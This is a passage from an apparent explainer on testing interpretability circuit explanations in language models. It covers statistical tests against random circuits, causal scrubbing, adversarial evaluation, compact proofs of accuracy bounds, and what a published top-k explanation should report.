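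### Testing a list against random ones

A listed share of 0.75 means little if random lists of the same size score 0.70. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn this comparison into a formal test. They draw 100 random circuits and test whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. With fewer than 29 random circuits, it couldn't pass even by beating all of them.

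On this test, the published circuits for the name task and for choosing a later year were both more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

Removing a published circuit did significantly more damage than removing an equally large random one from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true for every task. Removing a random set that happens to include a few essential connections can do as much damage as removing the whole circuit, so a report should state whether its random sets could overlap with the list.

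For the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, which makes T negative on the scale used here. The effect disappeared when the replacement values were zeros. A removal test with only one reference value could therefore have been badly misleading about these circuits.

They also devised three stricter tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is statistically unrelated to its normal performance. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with that of removing one from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing. Two circuits that had been deliberately built into models passed all three tests.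 Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. About half the connections in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

Passing the equivalence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a circuit had margins of 2 and 3 nats on two inputs and the full model had 4 and 1, they would look equivalent, because each has the larger margin on one input. A small sample also makes passing easier, because equivalence is the null hypothesis and rejecting it takes enough data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

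### Harder ways to switch off the tail

Keep-only tests normally replace the entire tail in one fixed way, so a search can find components that give the right answer only under that replacement. Several methods make it harder for a search to find such components.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Kramár and colleagues describe it as starting from the idea that an explanation implies many changes that should leave the computation unaffected. If the explanation is that a head carries only the gender of the first name, swapping in that head's output from any other prompt whose first name has the same gender should make no difference. The researcher makes many such swaps at once, replaces the outputs of unlisted parts with their outputs on unrelated prompts, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. This tests the claimed role of each component as well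 as the choice of components. A bare top-k list doesn't specify what its components carry, so causal scrubbing then becomes little more than a keep-only test. A wrong explanation can also pass if errors cancel out.

Another option is to switch off a random part of the tail on each run, or to let an adversary choose the part whose removal does the most harm. A list that works only when the whole tail is missing will then fail, but good lists can fail too. In the example from Niels and Iván, component A does the whole task and two constant components, −1 and +1, cancel. If a random test of the list {A} switches off each constant half the time, half the runs will have exactly one constant left, which spoils the output. An adversary would spoil it every time. This counts against the list only if the explanation was meant to cover how the constants cancel. An adversary can also exploit meaningless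 noise on individual prompts, so it should have to choose one pattern of removals for a whole batch.

The adversary can choose the prompts instead of the components. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for inputs on which the outputs of a circuit and its model differ most. For the later-year circuit, the worst case was a prompt about a dispute that began in 1694. The top answer was "95" for both the model and the circuit, and they differed only on less likely answers. In one of the worst cases for the circuit that completes Python documentation, the model's top answer was "node" and the circuit's was "file", with "node" third in the circuit's ranking. An average over typical prompts would not show that the worst failure is mild for the first circuit and serious for the second.

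### Proofs that charge for unexplained noise

The strictest method is to assume that everything an explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. The models have one layer and one attention head, and pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

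By ordinary standards this explanation is excellent. Zeroing the part of the attention scores that depends on position left average accuracy at 99.9%. In the part that depends on the numbers themselves, one direction is about 600 times as strong as the next. A top-1 summary of that part would seem to lose nothing. But a proof has to allow for the worst that the remaining directions could do:

| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
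|---|---|---|
| Checks all 16.8 million possible inputs | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Treats the attention and copying steps separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Uses the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The drop in the bound from 99.9% to 70.2% comes from not knowing how the unexplained parts combine. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs for grading an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

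A low bound is hard to interpret, though. A bound of 70% could mean either that the explanation misses something important or that the proof is too pessimistic. The noise in these models is small in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which grows quickly as the noise passes from one component to the next. For a language model with dozens of layers, the bound would almost certainly be useless at present. Proofs are worth doing for small models and for small parts of larger ones.

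### What a published list should state

At a minimum, a top-k explanation that makes a claim about behaviour should state:

- the behaviour, the prompts, and which prompts the researcher discarded
- the unit, the size of the pool, and anything that ran normally throughout, such as feed-forward blocks or earlier token positions
- the quantity and total behind the ranking, and how the researcher chose k
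- S and T on new prompts, with the raw scores and their uncertainty
- the same shares for matched random sets, and under a second reference value
- for sparse features, how much of the behaviour depends on the error term

This fits in a short paragraph. Suppose a paper about the model in the worked example contains the sentence "Heads 14.2 and 17.5 choose the right name." With invented figures for the details, an adequate version would be:

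> We ranked the model's 384 attention heads by the effect of removing each one, and chose the top two before testing. On 200 new prompts, the full model's margin for the right name was 2.0 nats (95% interval 1.8 to 2.2), and with no heads kept it was 0. Keeping only the top two, heads 14.2 and 17.5, gave 1.5 nats (75% of the full margin; interval 1.3 to 1.7). Keeping only the other 382 gave 1.1 (55%; interval 0.9 to 1.3), so much of the behaviour remains without the top two. Thirty random pairs from the same layers gave at most 0.1 nats when kept alone, and removing any one pair left at least 1.9. We replaced removed heads with their average outputs over similar prompts. When we used outputs from single prompts instead, the top two gave 68% of the full margin and the other 382 gave 57%. Feed-forward blocks and earlier positions ran normally, and we discarded no prompts.

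A label based only on a routing record can't meet this standard, because nobody has removed anything. It can still be accurate if it claims less. "Handled by expert 12" would become:

> Eight experts ran on this token in this layer. Expert 12 had the largest routing weight, 21%, and the other seven had 79% between them. We have not tested whether the prediction depends on expert 12.
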